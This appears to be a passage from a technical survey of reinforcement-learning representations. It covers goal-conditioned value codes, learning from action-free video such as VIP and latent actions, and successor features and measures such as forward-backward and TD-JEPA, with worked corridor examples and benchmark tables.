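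The failure affects codes that depend on both the state and the goal, like the distance in the example. HIQL, a widely used system, has such a code. One of its policies outputs the code of a nearby subgoal, and another chooses actions to reach it. Hyeon and colleagues replaced the value-trained code with one trained to help predict good actions. Success rose from 5% to 53% on camera-based cube tasks, and from 1% to 28% with four cubes and no cameras. Even with the new code, a hierarchy isn't always the best choice. On the two-cube task, HIQL rose from 26% to 42%, but a plain goal-conditioned version of IQL reached 69%.

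A code of the goal alone cannot make this mistake if it gives the exact value from every starting state. If two goals shared a code, the value of reaching either would be the same from every state, including the first goal. An agent at the first goal would then already be at the second, so the two must be the same goal. Hyeon and colleagues point out a drawback, which is that such a code has to keep every detail that distinguishes one goal from another, even irrelevant ones. The dual code avoids this only because it treats different observations of the same underlying state as one goal.

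### Why goals do not add up

An exact goal-conditioned value function provides the best policy for reaching any single goal, but it doesn't directly provide policies for other kinds of tasks, which Eysenbach and colleagues list as a limitation of their method. An engineer could still train a new policy for any reward function on an exact travel-time embedding, because it gives every state a different representation, since distinct states are never zero steps apart.

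Adding the optimal values for separate goals can overestimate the optimal value when their rewards are combined. Suppose cells 1 and 5 each give a reward of 1 on every visit. From cell 3, the optimal value is 9 for either reward alone, so the sum is 18. With both rewards present, the optimal value is still 9, because the agent can't be in both cells at once.

Penalties cause worse errors because they can reverse the choice of action. Suppose that each visit to cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and each entry into cell 4 gives a reward of −2. The table compares the two first moves from cell 3. The combined estimate is the best value for cell 5 minus twice the best value for a reward of 1 in cell 4.

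| First move | Cell 5 alone | Cell 4 alone | Combined estimate | True best value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 9.00 | 5.26 | −1.53 | 7.00 |
| Left | 7.29 | 4.26 | −1.24 | 5.67 |

The estimate favours moving left, as it also does in cells 1 and 2, so the agent would end up against the left wall and earn no reward. The error comes from the cell-4 column, which is based on a policy that keeps returning to cell 4, whereas an agent heading for cell 5 passes through cell 4 only once.

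For a fixed policy, the values add exactly. Always moving right from cell 5 earns 9 and incurs the penalty of 2 once, for a total of 7. Di Ventura and colleagues explain that the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, but the optimal value is a maximum over policies, and different rewards can have different best policies. Successor measures use the linearity for a fixed policy by recording how often that policy visits each state.

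Another shortcut is to treat the state with the highest reward as the goal. That works here because walking to cell 5 is the best plan. If entering cell 4 gave a reward of −10, the best plan would be to stay away and earn nothing, but the goal-reaching agent would still go to cell 5 and finish with −1. In the Hilbert-representation experiments, a goal-conditioned agent that used this shortcut on 16 simulated tasks with general rewards scored well below the policies trained to move in every direction of the code space.

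## Learning from state sequences that carry no action labels

A video shows which states follow which, but not the actions the agent took between them, so inverse models and action-conditioned predictors can't train on it. Several goal-conditioned methods can, including the Hilbert representations described above, because they learn the value of states, not of actions.

### Why V can do without actions

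Q(s, a, g) takes an action as input, so every training example must include one. V(s, g) takes only a state and a goal, and if transitions are deterministic, its training target needs no action either. Each action then leads to exactly one next state, so choosing the best action amounts to choosing the best next state, and a video shows next states.

*An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026) writes out the resulting version of the expectile loss. For a pair of consecutive states s and s′ and a goal g, it is

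|τ − 1(x < 0)| x², with x = r(s, g) + γ V̄(s′, g) − V(s, g).

Here 1(x < 0) is 1 when x is negative and 0 otherwise, and V̄ is a slowly updated copy of V. At τ = 0.9, the loss weights underestimates nine times as heavily as overestimates of the same size, so V moves towards the best next states in the data. In the version with actions, Q first learns the average outcome of each action, and V then moves towards the best of the Q values.

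Suppose a video shows an agent moving along the corridor by coin toss, with cell 5 as the goal. From cell 3 it is equally likely to go to cell 2 or cell 4, which gives targets of 0.66 and 0.81. Their average, 0.73, is too low for an agent heading for the goal. As τ approaches 1, the estimate rises to the correct value, 0.81. However, the agent can learn from V only that cell 4 is better than cell 2, not which action leads there, so it needs some labelled actions later.

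### Value-implicit pre-training

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, trained an image encoder on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks. Their method, VIP, defines V(o, g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ for an image o and a goal image g. The reward r is −1 for every frame except the goal. Training cuts clips from the videos, treats the last frame of each clip as its goal, and minimises

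−(1 − γ) E[ V(o₀, g) ] + log E[ exp( V(o, g) − r(o, g) − γ V(o′, g) ) ],

where o₀ is the first frame of a clip and o and o′ are consecutive frames within it. The first term pulls the codes of the first and last frames together. The second term grows when a frame is closer to the goal than one step plus γ times the next frame's distance, so it pushes earlier frames further away. As a result, the distance to the goal shrinks smoothly over a clip.

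Ma and colleagues derive this loss from the problem of finding the best policy over the people's unrecorded actions, which has an equivalent form containing only a value function. The actions are not needed if transitions are deterministic, because the expected value after an action is the value of the next frame.

After training, the encoder stays frozen. A goal image specifies each new task, and the reward for a step is the amount by which it reduces the distance to that image. In a simulated kitchen with a robot arm, a planner that maximised this reward succeeded 44% of the time when it could search widely. When the same planner used rewards from other encoders, more search often made it do worse because it exploited their errors. Online reinforcement learning succeeded 40% of the time with VIP's codes and reward, but 0% of the time with the same codes and a sparse reward.

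Ma and colleagues collected about 20 demonstrations per task on a real robot arm, with actions, and trained a policy to imitate them. In one version, steps with a higher VIP reward were given more weight in training. The table gives the success rates over ten attempts and includes R3M, an encoder trained on the same videos and their text descriptions, for comparison.

| Task | VIP, weighted imitation | VIP, plain imitation | R3M, weighted imitation |
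|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Push bottle | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Place melon | 60% | 10% | 0% |
| Fold towel | 90% | 20% | 0% |

An encoder trained only on the demonstrations failed every time, so the human videos were essential here. But every task had a goal image, and none had a reward that combined several places or included penalties.

### Intention-conditioned value functions

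Ghosh, Bhateja and Levine (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning from Passive Data via Latent Intentions*, learn a function V(s, s₊, z). It is the discounted number of visits to a state s₊, which need not be the goal, by an agent that starts in s and follows the best policy for a reward r_z. They call z an intention. If the intention is to reach cell 5, an agent starting in cell 1 passes through cell 3 after two steps, so with a discount of 0.9, V(1, 3, z) = 0.9² = 0.81.

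The model is V(s, s₊, z) = φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s₊), where T(z) is a matrix that depends on the intention. Each training step draws a transition, an outcome s₊ and an intention, and reduces

|α − 1(A < 0)| ( 1(s = s₊) + γ V̄(s′, s₊, z) − V(s, s₊, z) )²,

with A = r_z(s) + γ V(s′, z, z) − V(s, z, z). V(s, z, z) is the estimated value of s for the intention's own reward, so A is positive when the step from s to s′ served the intention. At α = 0.9, such steps count nine times as much as the others. For the intention of reaching cell 5, a step from cell 2 to cell 3 counts heavily and a step back to cell 1 counts little. The function therefore learns which states a purposeful agent would visit, even from a video of a coin-tossing one.

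Ghosh and colleagues prove a guarantee for new rewards. Suppose that, for every intention, the model's squared errors sum to at most ε. Then, for an agent following any of those intentions, a weighted sum of the features φ(s) approximates the value of any reward r, with squared errors that sum to at most ε Σ r(s₊)². In the experiments, every intention was to reach a goal state, so the guarantee may not cover the best policy for a dense reward.

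The main test used a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The encoder trained on 1 million frames without actions or rewards, and then an offline algorithm learned the task from 250,000 labelled transitions. The table gives success rates on four datasets, averaged over five seeds.

| Use of the unlabelled frames | Medium, diverse | Medium, play | Large, diverse | Large, play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
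| None | 45% | 45% | 18% | 26% |
| Contrastive encoder | 57% | 42% | 6% | 29% |
| Inverse model labels the frames | 46% | 75% | 33% | 35% |
| Intention-conditioned values | 66% | 75% | 32% | 35% |
| True labels for all frames | 75% | 75% | 42% | 41% |

The inverse model, trained on the labelled transitions, did as well as the intention-conditioned encoder on three of the four datasets. These were ideal conditions for it, because both sets of data came from the same robot. In a block-moving benchmark where the videos showed only agents with different bodies, the inverse-model approach failed completely, while the intention-conditioned encoder still helped. The encoder also did best on three of four Atari games after training on about 90 minutes of YouTube footage per game, followed by 100,000 labelled frames.

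### Credit for luck

If outcomes are random, the best next state is no longer the same as the best action. Suppose that from some state the agent reaches the goal with probability 0.1 whatever it does, and the episode then ends either way. Reaching the goal pays 1, so the true value is 0.1. The action-free loss sees a target of 1 in a tenth of the examples and 0 in the rest, and its minimum is at

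V = 0.1τ / ( 0.1τ + 0.9(1 − τ) ).

This value is 0.1 at τ = 0.5, 0.5 at τ = 0.9 and 0.92 at τ = 0.99, and it tends to 1 as τ approaches 1. An agent choosing between this gamble and a certain four-step walk to the goal, worth 0.66, would gamble if τ = 0.99. With action labels, Q averages the lucky and unlucky outcomes of each action before V estimates the value of the best action, so both stay at 0.1.

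Other methods that learn from successful outcomes have the same flaw. In *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022), the Connect Four opponent plays perfectly except that it occasionally fails to block the rightmost column. Stacking four pieces there sometimes wins quickly but usually fails, whereas careful play always wins.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge the bias but found that it was not a major problem in their experiments. Evidence from the "teleport" maze, which has random transitions, is mixed. *Abstraction for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its agents, in which only the high-level value function is action-free, lost less performance there, relative to IQL, than a version of HIQL did. But Stojanovic and Proutiere (2026), in *Switching Successor Measures for Hierarchical Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning*, found that a non-hierarchical version of their agent,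 whose values are action-free, reached 29% of goals in a teleport maze, against 25% for FB, which uses actions. That agent and FB differ in other ways too, so the bias may have hurt its performance while other advantages made up for it.

### What video can reveal about the state

Value learning is only one way to use video. An encoder can also learn by forward prediction, which predicts a later frame from the current one, or by temporal contrast, which distinguishes a frame and its true successor from two unrelated frames. Misra, Saran and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Principled Representation Learning from Videos for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that both recover the hidden state if the noise in the images is independent from one step to the next. They assume that no two states can produce the same image, that the networks are expressive enough, and that three conditions hold:

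- the videos cover every state that the agent can reach
- whoever acts in them ignores the noise
- any two states lead to different distributions of later frames.

The third condition rules out cases like the one in Rakelly and colleagues' four-state proof, where leaving out actions merges states that must be kept apart for some reward function. When all the conditions hold, the amount of experience needed for a later task doesn't grow with the complexity of the encoder.

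The result no longer holds when noise is correlated over time, because such noise helps to predict later frames. If a screen shows ten five-position corridors, each with its own walker, and the agent controls one walker, nothing distinguishes the agent's corridor from the rest without action labels. The encoder therefore has to keep all ten positions, which takes 5¹⁰ codes, nearly ten million, whereas an inverse model would need only five.

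Misra and colleagues turn this idea into a lower bound. For any ε between 0 and 1, if the encoder can output at most 2^(1/(4ε) − 1) different codes, there is an environment in which the agent falls more than ε short of the best return, however many videos it has and however long it practises afterwards. For ε = 0.01, the limit is about 17 million codes. The theorem is about discrete codes. A vector could store ten positions in ten numbers, but the agent would still have to discover which of those positions it controls.

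Their experiments used a grid world and two shooting games, with ten coloured diamonds drifting across the screen as noise. Without the diamonds, both forward prediction and temporal contrast supported good policies. With them, temporal contrast failed completely. The corridor example suggests why. Its light always shows opposite colours in frames three steps apart, but only half the time in two unrelated frames, so the colour alone helps to identify true pairs. Forward prediction still worked with the diamonds, though much less well in the grid world, and it got worse as they grew larger or more numerous. ACRO, the multi-step inverse model, trained with action labels and did best on every task.

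### Recovering the actions

To act, the agent must connect what it learned from video to its own actions. If the values are good, it can imitate a small log labelled with actions, giving more weight to steps that raised the value V, as VIP does on the real robot arm. An inverse model trained on that log can also label the video with actions, as in the maze test.

A third approach infers "latent actions" from video. In LAPO, a method by Schmidt and Jiang, an inverse model takes two consecutive frames and outputs a short code, and a forward model predicts the second frame from the first frame and that code. The code is too short to hold the whole second frame, so it has to encode what changed. A policy then learns to predict these codes, and a decoder trained on a small labelled set translates them into real actions.

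In *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies*, Lachapelle (2025) proves that a version of this method recovers the true actions when transitions are deterministic and continuous, different actions always have different effects, and the regions of states where the demonstrator takes each action are connected and overlap. If these conditions fail, the meaning of a code can change from state to state. In the corridor, code 1 could mean left in cell 2 and right in cell 3 without making prediction worse. The decoder would then need a label for every cell, instead of the single labelled move that would be enough if the codes kept their meaning.

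If outcomes are random, even unlimited video may not be enough to identify the actions. In *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity*, Schur (2026) gives the example of a television changing channel, where a video of the screen can't distinguish a broken set from a viewer with a remote control. But if the channel changes more often for some viewers than for others, the viewers must be causing some of the changes. Schur proves that videos labelled by demonstrator identify the actions, up to their names, if the demonstrators behave differently enough and there are at least as many of them as actions. The names can then be learned from a few labelled actions. *Offline Action-Free Learning of Ex-BMDPs by Comparing Diverse Datasets* (2025) uses differences between two agents' datasets to find the controllable part of the state.

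### How many labels are enough

Most recent tests measure how well an agent imitates a demonstrated task, so they give little evidence of how many labels a new reward function would need. In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors*, Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2025) used simulated robots with moving backgrounds, a shaking camera and changing colours. LAPO did worse than imitating the few labelled trajectories. Using the same labels earlier, while training the latent actions, raised performance 4.2-fold on average. With 2.5% of the data labelled, the agent reached 44% of the performance of imitation with every action labelled. When the videos came from other robots, however, the agent did no better than imitation from the labels alone.

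Fechner, Adnan and colleagues (2026), in *Segment to Focus*, reduced the need for labels by scoring predictions only on the pixels that show the agent, which an existing segmentation model finds. On robot-arm tasks with moving backgrounds, about 2,000 labelled steps were enough for nearly the best performance, while LAPO needed almost a hundred times as many. On the simulated robots, LAPO failed with every number of labels tried. With enough labels, Nikulin and colleagues' method outperformed the pixel-based one.

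In 2026 robot studies, the benefit of pretraining on action-free video depended heavily on the system. *Point Tracking Improves World Action Models* (2026) reports that it raised real-robot success from 10.0% to 57.5% with the same 50 labelled demonstrations per task, although inserting a peg remained difficult. In *Native Action-Prior Learning from Videos for World Action Models* (2026), a policy pretrained on video and then trained on 25 demonstrations outperformed every rival method trained on 50. The gain in success was smaller in *Surgical WAM* (2026), peaking at 86% with video pretraining and 79% without it, though pretraining halved the number of training steps needed.

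Pretraining on plain video prediction may add little for models that predict the result of an action. *DreamDojo* (2026) found that it helped only marginally, while pretraining with latent actions performed much closer to pretraining with true ones. *Olaf-World* (2026) varied the labelled data from none to 50 videos (about two hours). More labels made the model follow actions more accurately, with the steepest gains from the first few videos, but barely changed image quality.

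## Successor features and successor measures: computing the value of a new reward from predicted visits

The value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward, so one table of the policy's predicted visits is enough to compute its value under any reward function.

### The successor representation

Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced this table, the successor representation, on the argument that two states should have similar codes if similar states follow them. Its entry for a start state s and a later state s̃ is the expected discounted number of times that policy π enters s̃:

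M^π(s, s̃) = E[ 1(s₁ = s̃) + γ 1(s₂ = s̃) + γ² 1(s₃ = s̃) + … ].

The table below gives the entries for an agent that always moves right in the corridor, leaving out the light, with γ = 0.9.

| Start | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 7.29 |
| Cell 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 |
| Cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
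| Cell 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

Every row adds up to 10, because the agent enters one cell per step and 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. The value of a start cell is the sum of each entry in its row times the reward for that column, or V^π = M^π r for the whole table. Adding goal-conditioned values sent the agent the wrong way when the reward was 1 in cell 5 and −2 in cell 4. With that reward, the row for cell 3 gives the correct value, 9 − 2 = 7. Making the first action an input gives Q in the same way. An agent that moves left once from cell 3 and then always right has the row (0, 1, 0.9, 0.81, 7.29), so the value of moving left first is 7.29 − 1.62 = 5.67.

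The agent can learn the table one step at a time. The row for cell 3 is one visit to cell 4 plus 0.9 times the row for cell 4, so each logged step provides a training target, as it does for ordinary values. *Predictive representations*, a survey by Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), describes the table as a compromise. A model of single steps can predict almost anything about the future but needs a lot of computation, whereas the table stores some of these predictions in advance.

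Those answers hold only for the policy that always moves right. Under the cell-3 reward, the table correctly shows that this policy earns 0.9 from cell 1, 1 from cell 2 and nothing from the other cells. The best policy earns at least 4.74 from every cell, but the table doesn't show what that policy is. The rows are also a poor state representation for other policies. Cells 4 and 5 have identical rows, so an encoder that used them would give both cells the same representation. If entering cell 4 gave a reward of 1 and entering cell 3 gave a reward of −1, the agent should move right from cell 4 but left from cell 5.

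### Successor features and generalised policy improvement

A table with one column per state is impractical when the states are images. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the columns with a small number of features. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of d features, r(s) = φ(s)ᵀw. The successor features of a policy π are

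ψ^π(s, a) = E[ φ(s₁) + γ φ(s₂) + γ² φ(s₃) + … ],

for an agent that takes action a first and then follows π. The action value is then Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a)ᵀw. With one feature for entering cell 4 and another for entering cell 5, the successor features of moving right from cell 3 are (1, 9), and the weights (−2, 1) give 7 again. The features play the part of rewards in the learning rule, so any method for learning values can learn them.

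Once the agent knows the weights of a new reward, it can immediately compute the value of all its old policies on that reward. Barreto and colleagues combine those values through generalised policy improvement, where in each state the agent takes the action with the highest value under any of the old policies. Suppose the agent has learned two policies, always move left and always move right, and the cell-3 reward appears. The table shows the value of making each first move and then following each old policy.

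| Cell | Left, then always left | Left, then always right | Right, then always left | Right, then always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |

The agent takes the action with the largest entry in each cell, so it moves right from cells 1 and 2 and left from cells 4 and 5. In cell 3 the two actions tie, so it can step either way, and then it returns. This is the best policy for the cell-3 reward and earns 5.26 from cell 4, while neither old policy earns more than 1 from any cell.

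Barreto and colleagues prove two guarantees. If every estimated value is within ε of the truth, the new policy is worse than the best old policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ) in any state. The other guarantee compares it with the best possible policy for the new weights w. If the agent has optimal policies for tasks with weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the loss is at most

[ 2/(1 − γ) ] × ( φ_max × min over j of ‖w − w_j‖ + ε ),

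where φ_max is the length of the longest feature vector. This guarantee is weak unless the tasks are very similar. In the corridor with one feature per cell, the old policies are optimal for rewards in cells 1 and 5, and both are at distance 1.41 from the cell-3 reward. The bound allows a loss of 28, when no policy can lose more than 10, and the actual loss is zero.

In one of their experiments, an agent crossed four rooms to a goal and could pick up three classes of object on the way. The reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps, through 250 tasks in a row. Q-learning with successor features earned more than twice the average return of a method that reuses old policies in another way, which earned about twice as much as plain Q-learning. In another experiment, a simulated arm trained on 4 targets also improved on 8 others that it had never trained on. The features were the negated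 distances to all 12 targets, so by design they could express every test reward.

### One policy for every task vector

A library of separate policies grows with every task. Borsa, Barreto and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Successor Features Approximators*, instead trained one network, ψ(s, a, z), in which the vector z selects the policy. In the version that Touati and colleagues use, the policy for z is

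π_z(s) = the action a that maximises ψ(s, a, z)ᵀz.

Given a reward, the agent finds z by linear regression of the reward on the features. By the span theorem, π_z is optimal for that reward if ψ is exact and the reward is a weighted sum of the features.

If r(s) = φ(s)ᵀw and the features are not redundant, the regression returns z = w. Then ψ(s, a, w)ᵀw is the action value of π_w for the reward r. Since π_w always chooses the action with the highest ψ(s, a, w)ᵀw, it is greedy with respect to its own action values. It is therefore optimal, because otherwise some change of action would improve it. If r is not a weighted sum of the features, the regression finds the nearest weighted sum, and the agent optimises that instead.

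In practice the network is not exact, so Borsa and colleagues add generalised policy improvement, which lets the agent compare several vectors z on the same task. *Robust Successor Features* (2026) still builds on this combination. Touati and colleagues found that training the single number ψ(s, a, z)ᵀz works better than training every entry of ψ, because the policy uses only that number.

The theorem does not specify how to choose the features. Setting φ and ψ to zero everywhere satisfies all the equations, so the features need a training objective of their own, such as the latent prediction in RLDP or the travel times in Hilbert representations. Di Ventura and colleagues point out that, in this two-stage design, the first stage does not ensure that a network can accurately predict discounted sums of the features in the second, so errors from the two stages can compound.

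### Forward-backward representations

A successor measure extends the successor representation to continuous states by giving the discounted number of visits to any region of states. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, learn the features and their predicted sums together by factoring the successor measures of a whole family of policies. Their forward-backward method (FB) has a forward network F, which takes a state, an action and a vector z, and a backward network B. Touati and Ollivier give B a state and an action, but later work, such as *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026), gives it only a state. The factorisation is then

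M^{π_z}(s, a, s⁺) ≈ F(s, a, z)ᵀ B(s⁺) ρ(s⁺),

where ρ(s⁺) is how often s⁺ occurs in the training data and π_z chooses the action that maximises F(s, a, z)ᵀz. Given a reward, the agent averages the reward times B over the data,

z_r = E[ r(s) B(s) ],

and follows the policy for z_r. To see why this works, multiply the factorisation by r(s⁺) and sum over s⁺. The left side becomes the action value of π_z for r, and the right side becomes F(s, a, z)ᵀz_r. With z = z_r, the policy is greedy with respect to its own action values, so it is optimal, as in the span theorem. If the factorisation is exact, this holds for every reward function.

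In the corridor without the light, five dimensions are enough for an exact factorisation. Suppose all cells are equally common in the log, and let B(s⁺) be a list of five numbers with a 5 in the position of cell s⁺ and zeros elsewhere. Then z_r is the list of rewards, for example (0, 0, 0, −2, 1), and F(s, a, z_r) is the row of visits under the best policy for those rewards. From cell 3, F is (0, 0, 0, 1, 9) for moving right and (0, 1, 0.9, 0.81, 7.29) for moving left. The action values are 7 and 5.67, so the agent correctly moves right. When two rewards are added, their z_r vectors add too, but their action values need not, because F changes with z.

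To train F and B, the method uses the fact that future visits are the next state plus γ times the visits that follow it. The squared error in this equation is, up to a constant,

E[ ( F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s⁺) − γ F̄(s′, π_z(s′), z)ᵀB̄(s⁺) )² ] − 2 E[ F(s, a, z)ᵀB(s′) ].

Here (s, a, s′) is a logged transition, s⁺ is an unrelated state from the log, and the bars again mark slowly updated copies. The first term makes the prediction for s⁺ consistent from one step to the next. The second raises the prediction for the state the agent entered, so every transition is informative and the zero solution no longer minimises the loss. Each training step draws a new random z, and an extra term keeps the features in B uncorrelated. FB learns the visits of every π_z, whereas contrastive reinforcement learning learns only those of the policy that collected the data.

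FB is therefore only partly state-focused. B depends only on states, but F must distinguish actions so that the agent can choose between them, and the log must record those actions. Touati and Ollivier describe F as representing a state's future and B as representing the ways to reach a state.

The definition of F is circular because F must predict the visits of π_z but also defines π_z, so each update to F changes the policy whose visits it is predicting. Zheng and colleagues prove that the combined update is not a contraction, so the convergence proof for ordinary value learning does not apply. They also trained FB for 100,000 steps on a process with three states and three actions, small enough to compute the right answers. The error in predicted visits levelled off at a small value, about 0.04, and the policies remained slightly different from the best ones, although a perfect solution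 was available. Their one-step variant avoids the circularity by keeping the policy fixed.

Zheng and colleagues prove that when B takes both states and actions, an exact factorisation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state–action pairs, which is 20 for the corridor with the light. With fewer dimensions, the guarantee covers only rewards in the span of B, as with successor features. Touati and Ollivier bound the loss from imperfect training. If the predicted visits, relative to ρ, are off by at most ε on average from every starting point, the policy loses at most 3ε/(1 − γ) times the largest reward.

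"Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards" tested FB in two mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the game Ms. Pacman, first on reaching single goals. The success rate rose with the number of dimensions, and the best setting matched a version of Q-learning trained specifically on goals. With 25 dimensions in a four-room maze, the agent often stopped right beside its goal. The paper then combined goals without further training. Setting z to B(goal) minus a multiple of B for each forbidden position produced paths that avoided those positions, and adding B for two goals sent the agent to the nearer one. The paper shows example paths but no success rates for these combined rewards, so the evidence is weaker than for single goals.

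In Ms. Pacman, B received only the agent's position, while F received the screen, which also shows the monsters. The guarantee then covers every reward that depends only on position, including non-linear ones, and B uses no capacity on anything else. An engineer who knows which parts of the state the reward will depend on can shrink the problem by giving B only those parts.

*Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses FB as the base algorithm for moving agents from simulation to real robots, and *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) extends it to objectives other than a sum of rewards.

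### Proto successor measures

Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2024), in *Proto Successor Measure*, avoid the circularity by describing policies without reference to any reward. Under every policy, the visits to a state must equal the visits that start there plus those that arrive from other states. These balance conditions are linear equations that do not involve the policy. All successor measures are solutions to them, so each one has the form

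M^π = Φ w^π + b,

where Φ and b are the same for every policy and only the coordinates w^π change.

Their example has two states and two actions, stay and switch. The agent starts in the first state, γ = 0.9, and we measure visits as shares of the total discounted time. Let w₁ be the share in which the agent is in the first state and stays, and w₂ the same for the second state. The balance conditions determine the other shares from these two, so the agent's total share of time in the first state is (1 + 0.9w₁ − 0.9w₂)/1.9. No share can be negative, which confines (w₁, w₂) to a triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.9). If the reward is in the first state, the best corner is (1, 0), where the agent always stays and spends all its time in that state.

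Learning Φ and b requires many policies, but they need not be good. The method generates them from random seeds and minimises the same kind of loss as FB over all of them. The seed and the state together determine each policy's action. These policies never change during training, so their visits are a fixed target. When a reward arrives, the agent must search for the coordinates that give the most reward while keeping all visits non-negative, which takes more computation than the average FB uses. Stojanovic and Proutiere note that the method relaxes the assumption of linear rewards but requires a discrete set of policies.

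For simulated robots, Agarwal and colleagues split Φ into two factors and use one as the state features for universal successor features, so the span theorem applies again. With 128 features, this version had a higher average than FB in all four environments, for example 689 against 595 on Walker. When Jajoo and colleagues later compared the two with 512 features, FB did better on Walker.

### TD-JEPA: separate encoders for states and tasks

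The F network in FB has to extract useful features from the raw state, and no loss specifically trains a state encoder. Bagatella and colleagues add such a loss in TD-JEPA. In their motivating example, a robot moving through a building needs a code containing joint positions and speeds to control its legs, but it may only need a code for the building's layout to describe its tasks. TD-JEPA therefore trains a state encoder φ, which feeds the policy, and a task encoder, written B here because it does the same job as B in FB.

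A predictor T takes the code φ(s), an action and a vector z, and predicts the discounted sum of the task codes that policy π_z will encounter. The loss is

‖ T(φ(s), a, z) − B(s′) − γ T(φ(s′), a′, z) ‖²,

where a′ is the action that π_z chooses in s′ and the last two terms are fixed targets. RLDP predicts the codes that follow a few logged actions. In TD-JEPA, the term with γ extends the prediction over the whole future, and a′ comes from the policy being learned, so the log can come from any other policy. The output of T is an estimate of the successor features of B.

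Each training step has four parts:

1. The method draws logged transitions and random vectors z, and asks the current policies for the next actions.
2. It updates φ and T with the loss above, and B with a mirror-image loss, in which a second predictor starts from B(s) and predicts future values of φ.
3. It penalises correlated features in both encoders, as RLDP does.
4. It updates the policies, which see only φ(s), to maximise T(φ(s), a, z)ᵀz.

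Linear regression of the new reward on B then gives z, as with universal successor features. FB's loss multiplies each transition's prediction by the codes of all the other states in the batch, while TD-JEPA's loss compares each prediction only with its own target.

### What Bagatella and colleagues prove

The theory covers an idealised version with finitely many states and linear predictors that don't take actions as input. The first result rules out collapse if the predictors are always optimal for the current codes. It extends the argument for one-step prediction to targets that include the predictor's own estimate.

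Second, Bagatella and colleagues show that the encoder updates match those of losses that directly fit the successor measures as a product of φ, a matrix for each policy, and B. Third, they show that for any reward whose squared values sum to at most 1, the squared errors in value, summed over states and averaged over policies, are no larger than the squared error in the fitted table of visits. If the fit is perfect and each policy is optimal for its own reward in the span of B, the method returns an optimal policy for every reward.

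The second result assumes uncorrelated features, data spread evenly over the states, and symmetric transitions under every policy. Any policy that moves to a goal and stays there breaks the symmetry. Bagatella and colleagues show that they can drop these assumptions if they train B with a loss based on predicting backwards in time. But they have no practical way to train with that loss on data collected by other policies, so the algorithm they tested does not use it. The theory explains why that algorithm might work, but the evidence that it does comes from experiments.

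### Results on 65 tasks

The experiments cover 65 tasks on 13 datasets. Four datasets come from simulated control environments, with broad exploratory data and rewards such as running or standing. The other nine come from OGBench and have goal-reaching tasks and sparser coverage. The agents received either state variables or camera images. The table shows average returns out of 1,000 for the control environments and the percentage of goals reached for OGBench.

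| Features from | Control, states | Control, images | OGBench, states | OGBench, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 591 | 293 | 15% | 31% |
| Intention-conditioned values | 619 | 439 | 31% | 25% |
| Hilbert representations (HILP) | 620 | 391 | 38% | 33% |
| FB | 648 | 456 | 39% | 40% |
| RLDP | 610 | 526 | 27% | 39% |
| BYOL | 619 | 514 | 26% | 40% |
| BYOL-γ | 645 | 582 | 30% | 42% |
| TD-JEPA | 661 | 629 | 38% | 41% |

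The Laplacian features are eigenvectors that describe how states connect under a reference policy. BYOL predicts the next code and BYOL-γ predicts codes many steps ahead, both under the logged behaviour.

TD-JEPA is first or close to first in every column, and its clearest advantage is on control from images. With state variables it is only slightly better than FB and HILP on average, and it does much better on some tasks and much worse on others. In one medium-sized maze with exploratory data, FB reached 52% of goals from state variables and TD-JEPA reached 20%. On the task of moving a single cube, BYOL-γ succeeded 79% of the time, HILP 74% and TD-JEPA 34%.

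Comparing TD-JEPA with BYOL and BYOL-γ shows how the prediction target affects performance. On control from images, BYOL scores 514 by predicting one step of the logged behaviour, BYOL-γ scores 582 by predicting many steps of it, and TD-JEPA scores 629 by predicting many steps of the learned policies. On OGBench from images, the three score nearly the same. Bagatella and colleagues explain that predicting the logged behaviour can work well when the data resemble expert behaviour, as they do in OGBench.

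The network architecture mattered as much as the objective in some tests. On OGBench with state variables, FB reached 19% of goals without a state encoder, 22% with a single-layer one and 39% with a deep one, although no additional loss trained the encoder. On the control environments, a deep encoder slightly hurt FB and HILP. HILP scored 659 there without an encoder, close to TD-JEPA's 661, but 620 with the single-layer encoder used for it in the main comparison.

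A version of TD-JEPA with one encoder for both states and tasks did fairly well, but separate encoders did better more often than not. Replacing that version's prediction loss with a contrastive loss like FB's mattered most with images, where the prediction loss did better.

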